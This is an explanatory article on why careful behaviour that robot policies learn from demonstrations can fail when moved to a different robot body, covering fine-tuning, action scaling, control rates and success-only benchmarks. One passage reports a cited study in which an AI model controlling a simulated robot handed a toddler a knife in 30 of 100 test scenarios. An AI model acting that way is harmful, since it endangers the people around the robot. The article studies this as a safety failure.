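# Why safety behavior learned on one robot can fail on another

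## Robot bodies, learned policies and learned caution

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints, with a gripper or tool, called the end effector, at the tip. Engineers have traditionally programmed such arms one motion at a time, and most robots at work today are still programmed this way. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) put the number of single-purpose industrial units in use at around five million. A newer method replaces the hand-written program with a learned one. People steer a robot through a task repeatedly while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and a neural network learns to produce similar commands in similar situations. The learned program, called a policy, turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into robot commands.

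People who steer robots are usually careful: they approach a cup slowly, keep well clear of a colleague's arm and ease off when a drawer sticks. A policy trained on their recordings can learn these habits along with the task, and careful behavior learned this way is called learned caution. It can fail in cross-embodiment transfer, when someone uses what a policy learned on some robots to control a different one. Commands that were careful on one robot may produce a different speed, clearance or force on another.

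### From recordings to commands

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, set out the usual recipe for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. The training set holds a number of episodes, each a sequence of states and actions. A state $s(t)$ contains the instruction and the current observation, typically camera images plus proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints. An action $a(t)$ is a command such as "move the gripper two centimeters forward". Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until

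$$a(t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s(t)) \approx \rho(\cdot \mid s(t)),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of actions that the demonstrators took in that state, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy.

This formula has no term for harm. If the demonstrators always slowed down near a person, slowing down is part of $\rho$ and the policy will tend to do it. If nobody came near the robot during recording, the policy has to extrapolate when a person is nearby. Huang and colleagues conclude that even a well-trained VLA cannot guarantee safe execution, because imitation reproduces only what the data contain. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, a widely used VLA, had a collision avoidance rate of 23.1% on the SafeLIBERO benchmark. Adding a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones, raised the rate to 91.2%.

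Most current VLAs output actions in chunks. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 predicted 50 actions at a time, and the robot carried out 25 of them before the policy received a new image. At 30 to 50 actions per second, the robot moved for 0.5 to 0.8 seconds on old information, long enough for a hand to enter the workspace.

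### From commands to motion

Several steps lie between the policy's output and the movement of the arm. Software rescales the output from the common numerical range of training to the units of the particular robot (action normalization). Some policies, π0.5 among them, output target joint angles directly. Others output end-effector actions, which specify only where the gripper should go, and the robot's controller then has to find joint angles that put it there. Finally a fast inner loop turns the target angles into motor torques. A common textbook form for one joint is

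$$\tau = K_p\,(q_d - q) - K_d\,\dot q + g(q),$$

where $q_d$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed. The stiffness $K_p$ sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, $K_d$ damps the motion, and $g(q)$ holds the arm up against gravity.

The robot and its controller determine $K_p$, which matters a good deal for caution. Suppose an obstacle holds a joint 0.05 radians, about three degrees, short of its target. With a stiffness of 100 newton-meters per radian, the motor applies a torque of 5 newton-meters, which produces a force of 10 newtons half a meter from the joint, about the weight of a liter of water. With a stiffness of 1,000, the same target from the policy produces a force of 100 newtons. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that two robots may accept the same command for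 a displacement of the gripper and still behave differently in the physical world.

### What counts as the body

An embodiment is the robot body that a policy controls. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) represents it as a tuple of four items: kinematics (link structure, joint limits, reachable space), geometry (the space the robot occupies), actuation limits (velocity, acceleration, torque, braking) and a dynamics envelope that includes a model of stopping distance. For a policy that handles objects near people, the gripper, sensors and low-level controller also belong on the list, because the policy receives information and acts only through them.

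Each part of a robot's body affects caution differently. Links and joints determine where the elbow goes as the gripper moves to a cup, and *CrossSafe* (2026) points out that one gripper path can produce different whole-body motions on arms with different link lengths, joint axes and joint limits. The mass of the arm and its payload determines how far the arm travels after a stop command and how heavy it feels to a person it hits (its effective mass). The actuators limit speed and braking. The gripper determines how much force a close command produces at the fingertips. Sensors provide the signals that can trigger a cautious response. For example, a policy that learned to stop when joint torque rises needs a torque reading.

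### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing policy on a smaller set of recordings, usually from the robot that will do the work. *Green-VLA* (2026) follows a typical order, training first on all available robot data and then on a high-quality set from the target robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

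Garg and colleagues show that fine-tuning can help a policy work on a new robot but can also damage what it had already learned. They first ran π0.5 zero-shot, meaning without any training data from their own robot, a two-armed ALOHA-type research platform. The arms reached for the right cube in 80% of trials and for the right unfamiliar object in 70%, but grasped nothing. The researchers suspect small differences in the grippers and in the position of the overhead camera. Fine-tuning on recordings of people picking things up restored most of the grasping. However, it also made the robot take a green cube when the instruction named a purple one, and the robot no longer tried to carry objects to a container, as it had under the original policy. When the researchers added recordings of the original policy's own attempts to the training data, the robot placed objects successfully in 55% of trials,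 although no human had demonstrated placing.

Researchers disagree about how general such losses are. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about policies that learn new tasks in succession. But a policy that remembers its tasks could still lose its caution, and that loss would be harder to notice. Forgetting a task such as "place" causes a failure at the next attempt, but a policy that no longer slows near people keeps scoring well until a person comes near.

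The training objective explains why this can happen without anyone intending it. Fine-tuning minimizes the average error over the new recordings,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),a)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the demonstrator's. A situation absent from $D_{\text{new}}$ contributes nothing to the average. The policy's behavior there may survive, weaken or vanish as a side effect of changes that served other situations, and the training error will look the same in each case.

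### Meaning, motion and contact

Learned caution covers behaviors that depend on the body to very different degrees.

Some learned caution consists of judgments about meaning. "Keep the knife away from the child" depends on what a knife and a child are, so it applies to any robot arm that can lift a knife. But the robot also has to perceive the child to follow the rule. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models in six everyday scenarios, once as text and once controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but when controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real homes. The researchers attribute the difference between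 text and robot results to the models often misunderstanding their surroundings.

Habits of motion include slowing down near a person and keeping the forearm clear of a shelf. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the model halting a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resuming work only once the area is clear. Recognizing the person is a matter of meaning, but halting early enough depends on distance, time and how quickly that particular humanoid can stop. "Slow" and "near" are useful as safety margins, or gaps between normal operation and harm, only if they correspond to a real speed and a real distance on that robot.

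Habits of contact govern how a robot handles what it touches, such as how hard it grips a paper cup and whether it stops pushing when a drawer resists. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that even an instruction like "insert gently" may require the system to recognize the phase of contact, keep within force limits and set how far the arm yields. One test in their survey counts a trial as a failure if the force stays above 30 newtons for three consecutive steps. A firm grip can look much like a crushing one until the cup gives way, and they note that image recordings alone are generally insufficient for judging this kind of safety.

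A single action can draw on all of these. Someone who hands over scissors turns the handle towards the other person, moves slowly, and lets go at the first tug. A robot that has learned to do this might still turn the handle when its policy is moved to a new body, but no longer let go when the person tugs.

### Learned caution and enforced limits

An enforced limit, such as a speed cap in a safety controller or an emergency brake, is a bound that separate software or hardware maintains whatever the policy outputs. The international standard ISO 10218-2:2025 defines several protective measures for industrial robots, including speed and separation monitoring, which slows the robot as a person approaches. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) puts such measures in the prompt of a language model that directs a humanoid, including a maximum speed of 30% whenever a person is closer than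 one meter. Although the wording is exact, a rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. The same rule in a safety controller would cap the speed even if the model didn't follow it.

Developers themselves distinguish learned caution from guaranteed safety. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when people enter their operating area, but adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the vision-language-action model to hardware-specific controllers that manage collision-free motion and force. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter.

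Zhong and colleagues define the separation precisely. Their learned model ranks candidate actions, and a fixed test, computed from the particular robot's specification, removes every candidate that breaks a constraint. The robot therefore executes only actions that pass the test, even when the ranking is bad. Learned representations can be shared across robots, but stopping distance and joint limits must remain specific to each robot. The guarantee holds only if the specification is conservative with respect to the real robot, so a payload missing from the specification voids it.

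An enforced limit can also be wrong on a new body. A cap of 30% of top speed allows 0.3 meters per second on an arm whose top speed is one meter per second, and 0.6 on an arm twice as fast. But an engineer can find the number and recalculate it. Learned caution has no single number to correct because it is spread through the network's parameters, mixed with everything else the policy does. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* reports one way to narrow this difference, which is to train models to reason about a specific robot's constraints as stated in their instructions. Engineers can then edit the numbers, but the model still follows them only through learned behavior.

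### A light arm and a heavy arm

In a hypothetical case, a policy is trained on a light arm with a torque sensor in every joint. The demonstrators work in a busy room, slowing down whenever someone reaches across the table and closing the gripper gently. From them, the policy learns to approach slowly, grasp softly and stop closing the gripper when the torque readings rise. A company then buys a heavier arm with a different gripper and no joint torque sensors, and fine-tunes the policy for it. The new recordings show the tasks the company cares about but no people in the workspace, because staff kept clear of the moving arm for safety.

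After fine-tuning, the heavy arm does its tasks well, but its caution may have failed in two ways. The policy may no longer produce careful commands, because the new recordings included no situations in which it had to slow down for a person. Or it may produce the same commands as before, but the new body may approach faster, take longer to stop or squeeze harder when it carries them out. Testing whether the outputs have changed would detect only the first failure. The torque signal is a special case because the policy no longer receives its cue to stop, so it cannot respond to that cue even if it has retained everything it learned.

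Kim and colleagues expect priors such as avoiding humans or treating fragile objects with care to transfer more readily to a new robot than other parts of learned caution. They expect spatial constraints to need reworking for the new robot's geometry, payload and tools, and claims about contact to be the most specific to one body. They present this as a likely pattern, and researchers have done little to test it. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods for reusing robot learning by the stage at which the main work remains on a new robot. They placed none under safety and recovery, which they take as a sign that safe stopping has not yet become a central research target.

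## What transfers when a policy moves to a new robot

No laboratory owns enough robots to record every kind of body, so researchers pool their recordings. Open X-Embodiment established this approach in 2023 by combining demonstrations from a few dozen types of robot in one public dataset. Policies trained on many bodies mostly failed on new ones, although researchers had hoped they would transfer. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) ran five published VLAs on arms that those models had never controlled, and all five scored zero.

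Task skills have since begun to transfer between robots, and in 2026 several groups reported policies that work on new robot arms without any data from those arms. Their tests don't show whether cautious behavior transfers too.

### A common format for different bodies

Robots differ in the number and order of their joints, so a shared network needs a command format that fits all of them. The simplest solution is padding, where the network always outputs as many numbers as the largest robot needs and smaller robots ignore the surplus. In *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*, Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on a Franka Panda arm, which takes eight numbers, and the small SO101, which takes six. If engineers assign these numbers in order, the sixth turns a wrist joint on the Panda but moves the gripper on the SO101, so the network has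 to infer from the data which robot it is controlling.

End-effector actions avoid this confusion by describing only the gripper's motion. In EASG, a method that Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, propose, the policy outputs a small displacement and rotation of the gripper. Software adds these to the current pose to get a target pose $T^*$, and then computes

$$q^* = \mathrm{IK}(T^*;\, q),$$

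where $q$ stands for the current joint angles and IK for inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put the gripper in a given pose. The policy's contribution ends at $T^*$, and the robot and its controller determine the rest. A shared format does not guarantee that skill will transfer. Some of the VLAs that scored zero already used end-effector actions.

Latent actions replace physical units with a learned code. An encoder compresses what happened between two moments into a short vector $z$, the shared policy learns to predict $z$, and a separate decoder for each robot $r$ turns it into commands, $a_r = D_r(z)$. A new robot needs its own decoder, which has to be trained on recordings of that robot. If the robot moves briskly in those recordings, its decoder will turn the code for "approach the cup" into a brisk motion, even if the same code produces a gentle one on other robots.

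It is also hard to tell whether a learned representation still contains information about the body it came from. In *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026), a linear classifier identified which of three bodies had produced a representation only 39.6% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, but a stronger classifier was right 98.3% of the time.

LAP, short for language-action pre-training, represents robot actions in plain language. Software converts recorded gripper motion into phrases such as "move forward 5 cm", and the policy's language model learns to predict them. The reasoning is that a pretrained model has already learned words like "forward" and "cm", whereas training on arbitrary action codes can degrade what it has learned. Generating text is too slow for control, so a smaller network attached to the model, called the action expert, produces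 the robot's commands 25 times a second.

The phrases leave out much that matters for caution. Each one describes only the net movement over a chunk of actions, rounded to the centimeter, so a straight path and a detour around a glass get the same phrase if they end in the same place. The phrases also omit force. The action expert trains on the full recorded motion, so it can still learn the detour, but the shared vocabulary doesn't help it do so.

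EASG also uses text, but with numbers instead of phrases. It draws the gripper's axes onto the wrist-camera image and supplies the distance to the nearest surface ahead of the gripper. With these aids, Qwen-3.8-27B, a general vision-language model with no robot training, completed 79.4% of 180 trials across six simple tasks on a UR3 arm. Without either aid, it completed none. The command specifies direction, distance, rotation and gripper opening, but not speed or force. A model used this way has never been trained to imitate a careful demonstrator, so any caution in its behavior must come from its training on text and images.

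Finally, developers can describe the robot's shape to the policy. Suzuki and colleagues gave π0.5 a separate input for each joint and, in alternate layers of the network, had each joint exchange information mainly with its neighbors. They also added each joint's type, axis, angle limits and contact properties. In simulation with the Panda, average success over three tasks rose from 19.7% to 47.4% (300 trials per condition), though success on one task fell from 18.3% to 5.7%. When they trained a single policy for both the Panda and the SO101, the gain was smaller, from 17.5% to 20.7%. They tested only on robots they had trained on, so these results don't show whether a policy would transfer to a new robot. The description also omits mass, top speed and braking, which a policy would need to judge how early to slow down.

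### Results on new arms

Three research groups have tested policies on real robot arms that were not in the training data. The table also lists the comparison robots for two of these groups.

| Policy | Robot | Tasks | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAP-3B | Custom Franka Panda, YAM and Kinova | Two per robot, such as sorting objects or pulling a tissue from a box | 120 | 52% on average |
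| Contact-Anchored Policies | Stretch 3 (main test robot) | Picking up 25 unfamiliar objects | 250 | 83% |
| Contact-Anchored Policies | Franka FR3 | Picking up 10 unfamiliar objects | 100 | 79% |
| Contact-Anchored Policies | xArm 6 | Picking up 10 unfamiliar objects | 100 | 83% |
| Contact-Anchored Policies | UR3e | Picking up 10 unfamiliar objects | 100 | 70% |
| EASG, fine-tuned | UR3 (training robot) | Six harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg | 180 | 63.9% |
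| EASG, fine-tuned | Flexiv | The same six tasks | 180 | 62.2% |

LAP-3B is the version of LAP that Zha and colleagues tested on real robots. It did about twice as well as the best of the control policies, which shared its training data and basic design but represented actions differently. An older policy, π0.5, fine-tuned on DROID, a large dataset recorded on a standard Franka setup, matched LAP-3B on that setup but scored zero on every new robot. It failed even on another Franka Panda that had a different gripper and wrist camera.

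In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 23 hours of demonstrations that people collected with a handheld gripper carrying an iPhone as its camera. They then mounted the same design of gripper and phone on four robots. Instead of an instruction in words, the policy receives the point in space where the gripper should touch the object. All four robots ran the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained network), and the researchers adapted only the gripper mount and the inverse kinematics. They attribute the UR3e arm's lower score to its short forward reach, but the reported uncertainty for that arm is 15 points either way, so part of the gap could be chance.

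Yi and colleagues also kept the gripper the same. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.8-27B on 30 demonstrations per task from the six-jointed UR3, then ran the fine-tuned model unchanged on a seven-jointed Flexiv arm, starting each trial from a matching gripper pose. The Flexiv succeeded 112 times and the UR3 115 times. This is good evidence that the skill transfers to a different arm, at least for slow tabletop work with a familiar gripper, but the experiment didn't test what happens to a learned grip when the gripper changes.

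Success on a new robot does not prove that anything transferred, because the task may be easy for that robot. In an example with 29 robot bodies from *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself*, policies carried over from another body succeeded 35.4% of the time on average, and policies trained from scratch on the new body succeeded 34.6% of the time. The paper also tests whether similarity between bodies predicts good transfer. A predictor that used detailed body features had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the real outcome, while one that used only whether the robot was an arm had a correlation of 0.83. An engineer who moves a policy between two similar-looking arms therefore has little reason to assume that the similarity will preserve the policy's skill, and even less reason to assume that it will preserve the policy's caution.

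### What companies report

Developers of commercial models make broader claims with less detail. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a company statement from the start-up Dream Labs, introduces Dream-1, a policy for two-armed robots with parallel grippers. It shows Dream-1 on 27 simulated robots that the model had never controlled, with up to five selected runs for each, and in 21 clips of real robots. The company also says Dream-1 can control the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. Dream Labs itself describes "early signs" of transfer to new bodies.

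The company picked the runs, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds or collides with something. The videos play at three to eight times real speed, which makes it hard to judge how gently a gripper makes contact. Some tasks do give a little information about force. Dream-1 puts an egg into a carton, and if the egg arrives whole, the gripper squeezed it with less force than would break it.

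*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report, credits a mechanism called Motion Transfer with letting Google DeepMind's model learn from the data of several different robots. In the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) stated that the model can transfer motions learned on one robot to another without specialized training for each. The on-device model of July 2026 also uses this technique, and according to Google DeepMind (2026) it works even on robots with drastically different shapes.

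The newest model in the series dates from November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA and lists safety, dexterity and reliability among its improvements. All of these claims come from the developer. The claims about transfer concern whether a new robot can do the task and how many examples it needs. A robot could pass both tests while moving faster or pressing harder than the previous one.

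### What a success rate leaves out

The academic tests have the same gap. Cui and colleagues, Yi and colleagues, and the main text of *LAP* report no counts of collisions or near misses and no measurements of contact force or speed. Suzuki and colleagues record the average time of successful runs, but that doesn't show how fast the gripper was moving when it touched something.

The cause lies in how these studies define success. A run counts if its final state $x_T$ belongs to a set of goal states $G$:

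$$\text{success} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_T \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Safety depends on the whole run, including the smallest clearance, $\min_t d(t)$, and the largest contact force, $\max_t F(t)$. Two runs can differ widely in both and still end in the same state. A score based only on the final state is the same for a robot that scrapes the cabinet on its way to the drawer and one that clears it by five centimeters.

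The success criteria in Yi and colleagues' tests cover only the end result. The ring must be on a peg, the laptop lid must be stable and open beyond 60 degrees, and the drawer must be within two centimeters of closed. The UR3 and the Flexiv have different low-level controllers and may press with different force, but an arm that forced the ring onto the peg would score as well as one that eased it on. The instructions to the model include a warning that the distance reading "does not guarantee clearance for the entire gripper", but the results include no measurement of clearance.

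Cui and colleagues had the Stretch robot fetch a bag of coffee beans from a cabinet, with a vision-language model checking each stage. The robot passed the door-opening stage in all 10 attempts but completed the whole task in 6. In some attempts it opened the door only partway, then collided with it while reaching for the bag. These collisions came to light only because they spoiled the next stage, so a test that ended with opening the door would have recorded a perfect score.

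The way the simulator sorts outcomes also hides lesser contacts. It first checks whether the robot lifted the target object by more than three centimeters and, if so, records the run as a success. It checks whether the gripper touched another object only when the run failed, so a run that knocks over a neighboring cup and then lifts the right one counts as an ordinary success.

Automatic retries add to the problem. Allowing up to ten retries raised picking success on the Stretch from 83% to 90%, but each extra attempt was another chance to bump or squeeze something. The final score counts a success on the sixth try the same as a clean first grasp.

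Some common practices may work against caution. The simulator stops each run after 80 steps, so a policy that waits too long fails. When preparing the training data, Cui and colleagues also skip recorded frames until the gripper has moved more than 0.3 centimeters or has clearly turned, opened or closed. At 30 frames per second, a hand creeping forward at 3 centimeters per second covers 0.1 centimeters per frame, so the filter keeps roughly every fourth frame and the hand appears to move about four times as fast. The researchers added the filter because idle frames after the grasp had taught the policy to stop before it lifted the object properly, but the filter also removes a demonstrator's pause before touching something fragile.

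Success rates give some information about safety. A violent collision usually makes the task fail, and a policy that succeeds 62% of the time can have collisions that do so in at most 38% of its runs. That bound is far too loose to show that the policy is safe near people, and it excludes contacts that leave the task intact.

Counting collisions in the same trials would help, but would not be enough to rule out rare harms. If $n$ independent trials pass without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For the 180 Flexiv trials, that limit is 1.7%, or one run in 60. At that rate, a robot that handles a few hundred objects a day would hit something several times a day.

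Speed would be the easiest of the missing measurements to add. When Yi and colleagues recorded their demonstrations, they logged the gripper's pose 20 times a second, which is enough to calculate how fast the demonstrators approached each object. A similar log from the Flexiv would show whether the policy still approached as slowly on the new arm. Measuring force requires a sensor in the wrist or joints, or at least an estimate from the motor currents, and measuring clearance requires a model of everything around the arm.

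## How action scaling and control rate change a learned speed

A policy that has learned to approach a cup slowly outputs numbers on a common scale, usually from −1 to 1, which the robot's software converts into motion. The gripper's speed depends on the range of motion the scale represents and on how many commands the robot carries out each second. The robot's setup determines both, so the policy has not learned a speed in millimeters per second.

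### From an output to a speed

Developers normalize actions because robots take commands of different sizes. A Berkeley dataset from a UR5 arm has displacements of up to 20 millimeters per step, and one from a Fanuc arm stops at 10. Before training, software rescales every command to the common range, often using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the dataset, $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$. When the policy runs, software reverses the calculation. An output $u$ becomes a displacement per step of

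$$\Delta = q_{01} + \frac{u+1}{2}\,(q_{99}-q_{01}),$$

which simplifies to $\Delta = s\,u$ if the range runs from $-s$ to $s$. Some policies use the dataset's mean and standard deviation instead, with $\Delta = \mu + \sigma u$. If the robot carries out $f$ steps per second, the commanded speed is

$$v = \Delta \times f.$$

The table follows an output of 0.2 through this calculation on two hypothetical robots.

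| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Range of the scale | ±20 mm per step | ±50 mm per step |
| Rescaled displacement | 4 mm | 10 mm |
| Control rate | 10 Hz | 20 Hz |
| Commanded speed | 40 mm/s | 200 mm/s |

Robot A takes five seconds to cover the last 20 centimeters to the cup, and Robot B takes one. Someone whose hand is in Robot B's way has a fifth of the time to move it.

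An output of zero can still move the robot. If the demonstrators mostly pushed forwards, and the recorded motion runs from −30 to 90 millimeters per step, zero decodes to the midpoint, which is 30 millimeters forwards per step.

Control rates vary as much as ranges do. *Normalization statistics*, a page in the documentation of openpi (Physical Intelligence's public code for π0 and π0.5), lists 20 Hz for UR5e and Franka arms, 50 Hz for ARX and ALOHA arms, and 15 Hz for the DROID setup. If an arm runs actions learned from 50 Hz recordings at 20 Hz, it moves at 40% of the original speed. If it runs actions learned at 20 Hz at 50 Hz, it moves at 2.5 times the original speed. The slower arm is not always safer, because the robot also takes new images less often. With 25 actions between images, as in the π0.5 setup described earlier, the time between images grows from half a second to 1.25 seconds.

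The formula for $v$ holds for displacement commands. DROID's commands are joint velocities, so a lower control rate doesn't change the speed, but each command lasts longer and the arm travels farther before the next one. The gripper's speed also depends on the length of the arm. A joint turning at 0.2 radians per second moves a gripper half a meter away at 100 mm/s, and a gripper one meter away at 200 mm/s.

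### Where a new robot's statistics come from

In openpi, the engineer chooses whether fine-tuning reuses the statistics from pretraining or computes new ones from the new robot's recordings. The documentation says reuse can help if the new robot resembles one in the pretraining data, because its actions will look more "familiar" to the model. It advises trying both and keeping whichever works better on the task. An engineer who follows this advice will choose by success rate, which, as the previous section explained, is a poor indicator of speed.

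In LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robot-learning library, the same choice depends on a single option in the launch command. Hugging Face's *MolmoAct2 Policy* describes how this works for MolmoAct2, an open VLA from the research institute Ai2. LeRobot computes the statistics from the new dataset if training starts from the originally released model, and restores the saved statistics if training starts from a model that LeRobot saved. Older versions of the library stored the statistics inside the network's weights, but they have since moved to a separate processing step, as Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* describes. This makes the statistics easier for engineers to inspect, but also makes it easier to combine a network with the wrong ones.

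For GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's open robot model, the training program in LoongForge's *Quick Start* reads the scaling statistics from files in the new robot's dataset folder. With OpenVLA, an older open model, each call specifies which dataset's statistics to use. The example on its model card uses BridgeData V2, which researchers recorded on a small WidowX arm, so anyone who copies that line for another arm gets the WidowX's scale. A faster variant, OpenVLA-OFT, identifies the robot from a keyword in the launch command. dexverse, which publishes a version for robot hands, warns that if no keyword matches, the program silently uses the settings for LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a different robot.

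*Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) measured the effect of swapping in a related dataset's statistics while leaving the network unchanged. The swap makes the same internal action decode to a different physical one. Success fell from 28 of 28 runs to 2 of 28 in one test and from 26 of 26 to 0 of 26 in another, as cited in Attri's *ActionABI*.

These tests replayed actions, and a replay cannot adjust to new images. A policy that does adjust may correct its gripper's overshoot and finish the task, but faster than anyone intended. This is an inference, but that outcome would be more dangerous than a collapse because the success rate would look normal and people would be less likely to notice the problem.

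### Tracking, caps and smoothing

The gripper's actual speed still differs from the commanded speed. In a simulation with 90 recorded motions, Attri estimated that the arm moved a median of 0.67 times the commanded amount per command, a shortfall caused by the controller.

The arm's actual speed probably depends on which pose the software adds each displacement to. If the software uses the measured pose, as EASG does, and the arm covers only 60% of each displacement before the next command arrives, Robot A's commanded 40 mm/s becomes 24 mm/s. A stiffer controller that covers 95% reaches 38 mm/s with the same commands. If the software adds each displacement to the previous target instead, the arm eventually moves at the commanded speed, a fixed distance behind the target.

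The choice matters even more once something blocks the gripper. Assume the policy outputs the same actions in every case and the controller stiffness at the gripper is 500 newtons per meter. If each target is set from the measured pose, it stays one step ahead of the gripper, so Robot A pushes with 2 newtons and Robot B with 5. If each target is set from the previous target, it keeps moving, and after one second Robot A pushes with 20 newtons and Robot B with 100.

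Most controllers also cap the speed. A cap prevents the worst outcomes, but it can erase the difference between careful and ordinary motion. Say that the demonstrators on Robot A moved at 120 mm/s when alone and at 40 mm/s near a colleague, which corresponds to outputs of 0.6 and 0.2. On Robot B, the same outputs command 600 and 200 mm/s. With a cap of 250 mm/s, the robot moves at 250 when alone and 200 near a person. A threefold reduction has shrunk to a fifth, and the robot hardly seems to react to people at all. (Whether 200 mm/s is acceptable in a collision depends on mass and body part, a later subject.)

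Engineers sometimes also smooth the commands by averaging each one with those before it. *ActionGround* (2026) reports that uniform smoothing steadies the motion but flattens the quick corrections that a policy needs during contact. Smoothing also delays stopping. If a filter keeps 80% of the previous command at each step, Robot A travels another 16 millimeters after the policy outputs a stop, and Robot B travels another 40.

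### Axes, joint order and signs

A command also has a direction, and setups define their axes differently. "Forward" may mean away from the robot's base or along the gripper's fingers. If the gripper points at the table, a gentle forward approach learned under the first definition becomes a downward push at the same speed under the second.

The order of the numbers also varies, as in the earlier comparison of the Panda and the SO101. In openpi's format, joint angles are measured from the zero position that each robot's software reports, so the same target angle can produce different poses on different robots.

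Conventions can change even on one robot. A LeRobot update moved the zero position of the small SO100 and SO101 arms from fully extended to the middle of each joint's range, and reversed the direction of one shoulder joint. Hugging Face warns that without a correction, the arm "may move in the wrong direction" when it runs MolmoAct2's original weights. Fine-tuning from those weights requires the same correction. The update also introduced joint positions that run from −100 to 100 across each joint's range. One unit is then 0.9 degrees on a joint with 180 degrees of travel and 1.35 degrees on a joint with 270, so the same change in units over the same time turns the second joint 50% faster.

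Attri tested whether software could recover such conventions from recordings alone. Across the 90 simulated motions, the software identified the order of the command channels with 80% accuracy and their signs with 84%, but their scale with only 31%, because the controller's incomplete tracking distorts the apparent scale. In an audit of 35 public datasets, Attri also found at least five conventions for which gripper values mean open and closed. A reversed sign is usually obvious at the first movement. With a wrong scale, the robot does roughly the right thing at the wrong speed, and the error is hard to find from logs.

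### What new demonstrations correct

Fine-tuning on recordings from the new robot repairs much of this. Suppose a demonstrator makes a displacement $a$. Training with a range of $\pm s_{\text{train}}$ teaches the network to output $a/s_{\text{train}}$, and when the policy runs with a range of $\pm s_{\text{run}}$, the robot moves by

$$a \times \frac{s_{\text{run}}}{s_{\text{train}}}.$$

As long as both ranges are the same, they can in principle come from either the old robot or the new one, and the policy will still learn the new operators' speed.

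A small test supports this. In *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task*, Hugging Face user oku006 trained two versions of a table-clearing policy on 33 recordings in which the operator moved at about a fifth of DROID's average speed. One version scaled actions with DROID's statistics and the other with statistics from the new recordings. On five recordings held back from training, the first commanded 92.1% as much motion as the human and the second 92.8%. Their average velocity errors were also nearly equal. The test compared predictions with recordings and did not use a robot, but it indicates that the network learned the slow pace under both scales. The formula implies that the second version would move roughly five times too fast if it were run with DROID's statistics.

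Fine-tuning on Robot B may not correct the policy's speed near people, because none of the new recordings include a person nearby. The new operators work alone at 300 mm/s, so the policy learns to output 0.3 where it used to output 0.6. To approach a person at the original 40 mm/s, it would have to output 0.04, but the new data has no examples of this. The policy might keep its old output of 0.2, which now means 200 mm/s. It might also halve that output along with the rest, which gives 100 mm/s, or stop reacting to people and continue at 300 mm/s. The rescaling in this example is arithmetic, and oku006's test offers some evidence that a policy learns its operators' pace. The policy's behavior near a person is an inference, and only a test with a person or a dummy in the workspace can show what it would do.

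Including people in the new recordings would supply the missing correction if the operators slow down for them. Even then, the habit may not carry over fully. *ActionGround* reports that every VLA in its experiments began placing objects at nearly full speed and overshot targets that required sub-centimeter precision. Robot recordings show slowing down before placing an object much more often than slowing down for a person.

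### Matching action distributions

Several groups treat the mismatch between robots' actions as a separate problem, mainly to make fine-tuning succeed with less data. In *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation*, Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first use motion recordings, without images or instructions, to train the part of the network that produces actions. A learned label for each dataset helps the network interpret that dataset's numbers. They report smoother motion and more decisive behavior on tasks with few demonstrations. Decisiveness helps when a robot hesitates needlessly over a simple task such as picking up a cup, but some of the hesitation that this training removes may be appropriate caution.

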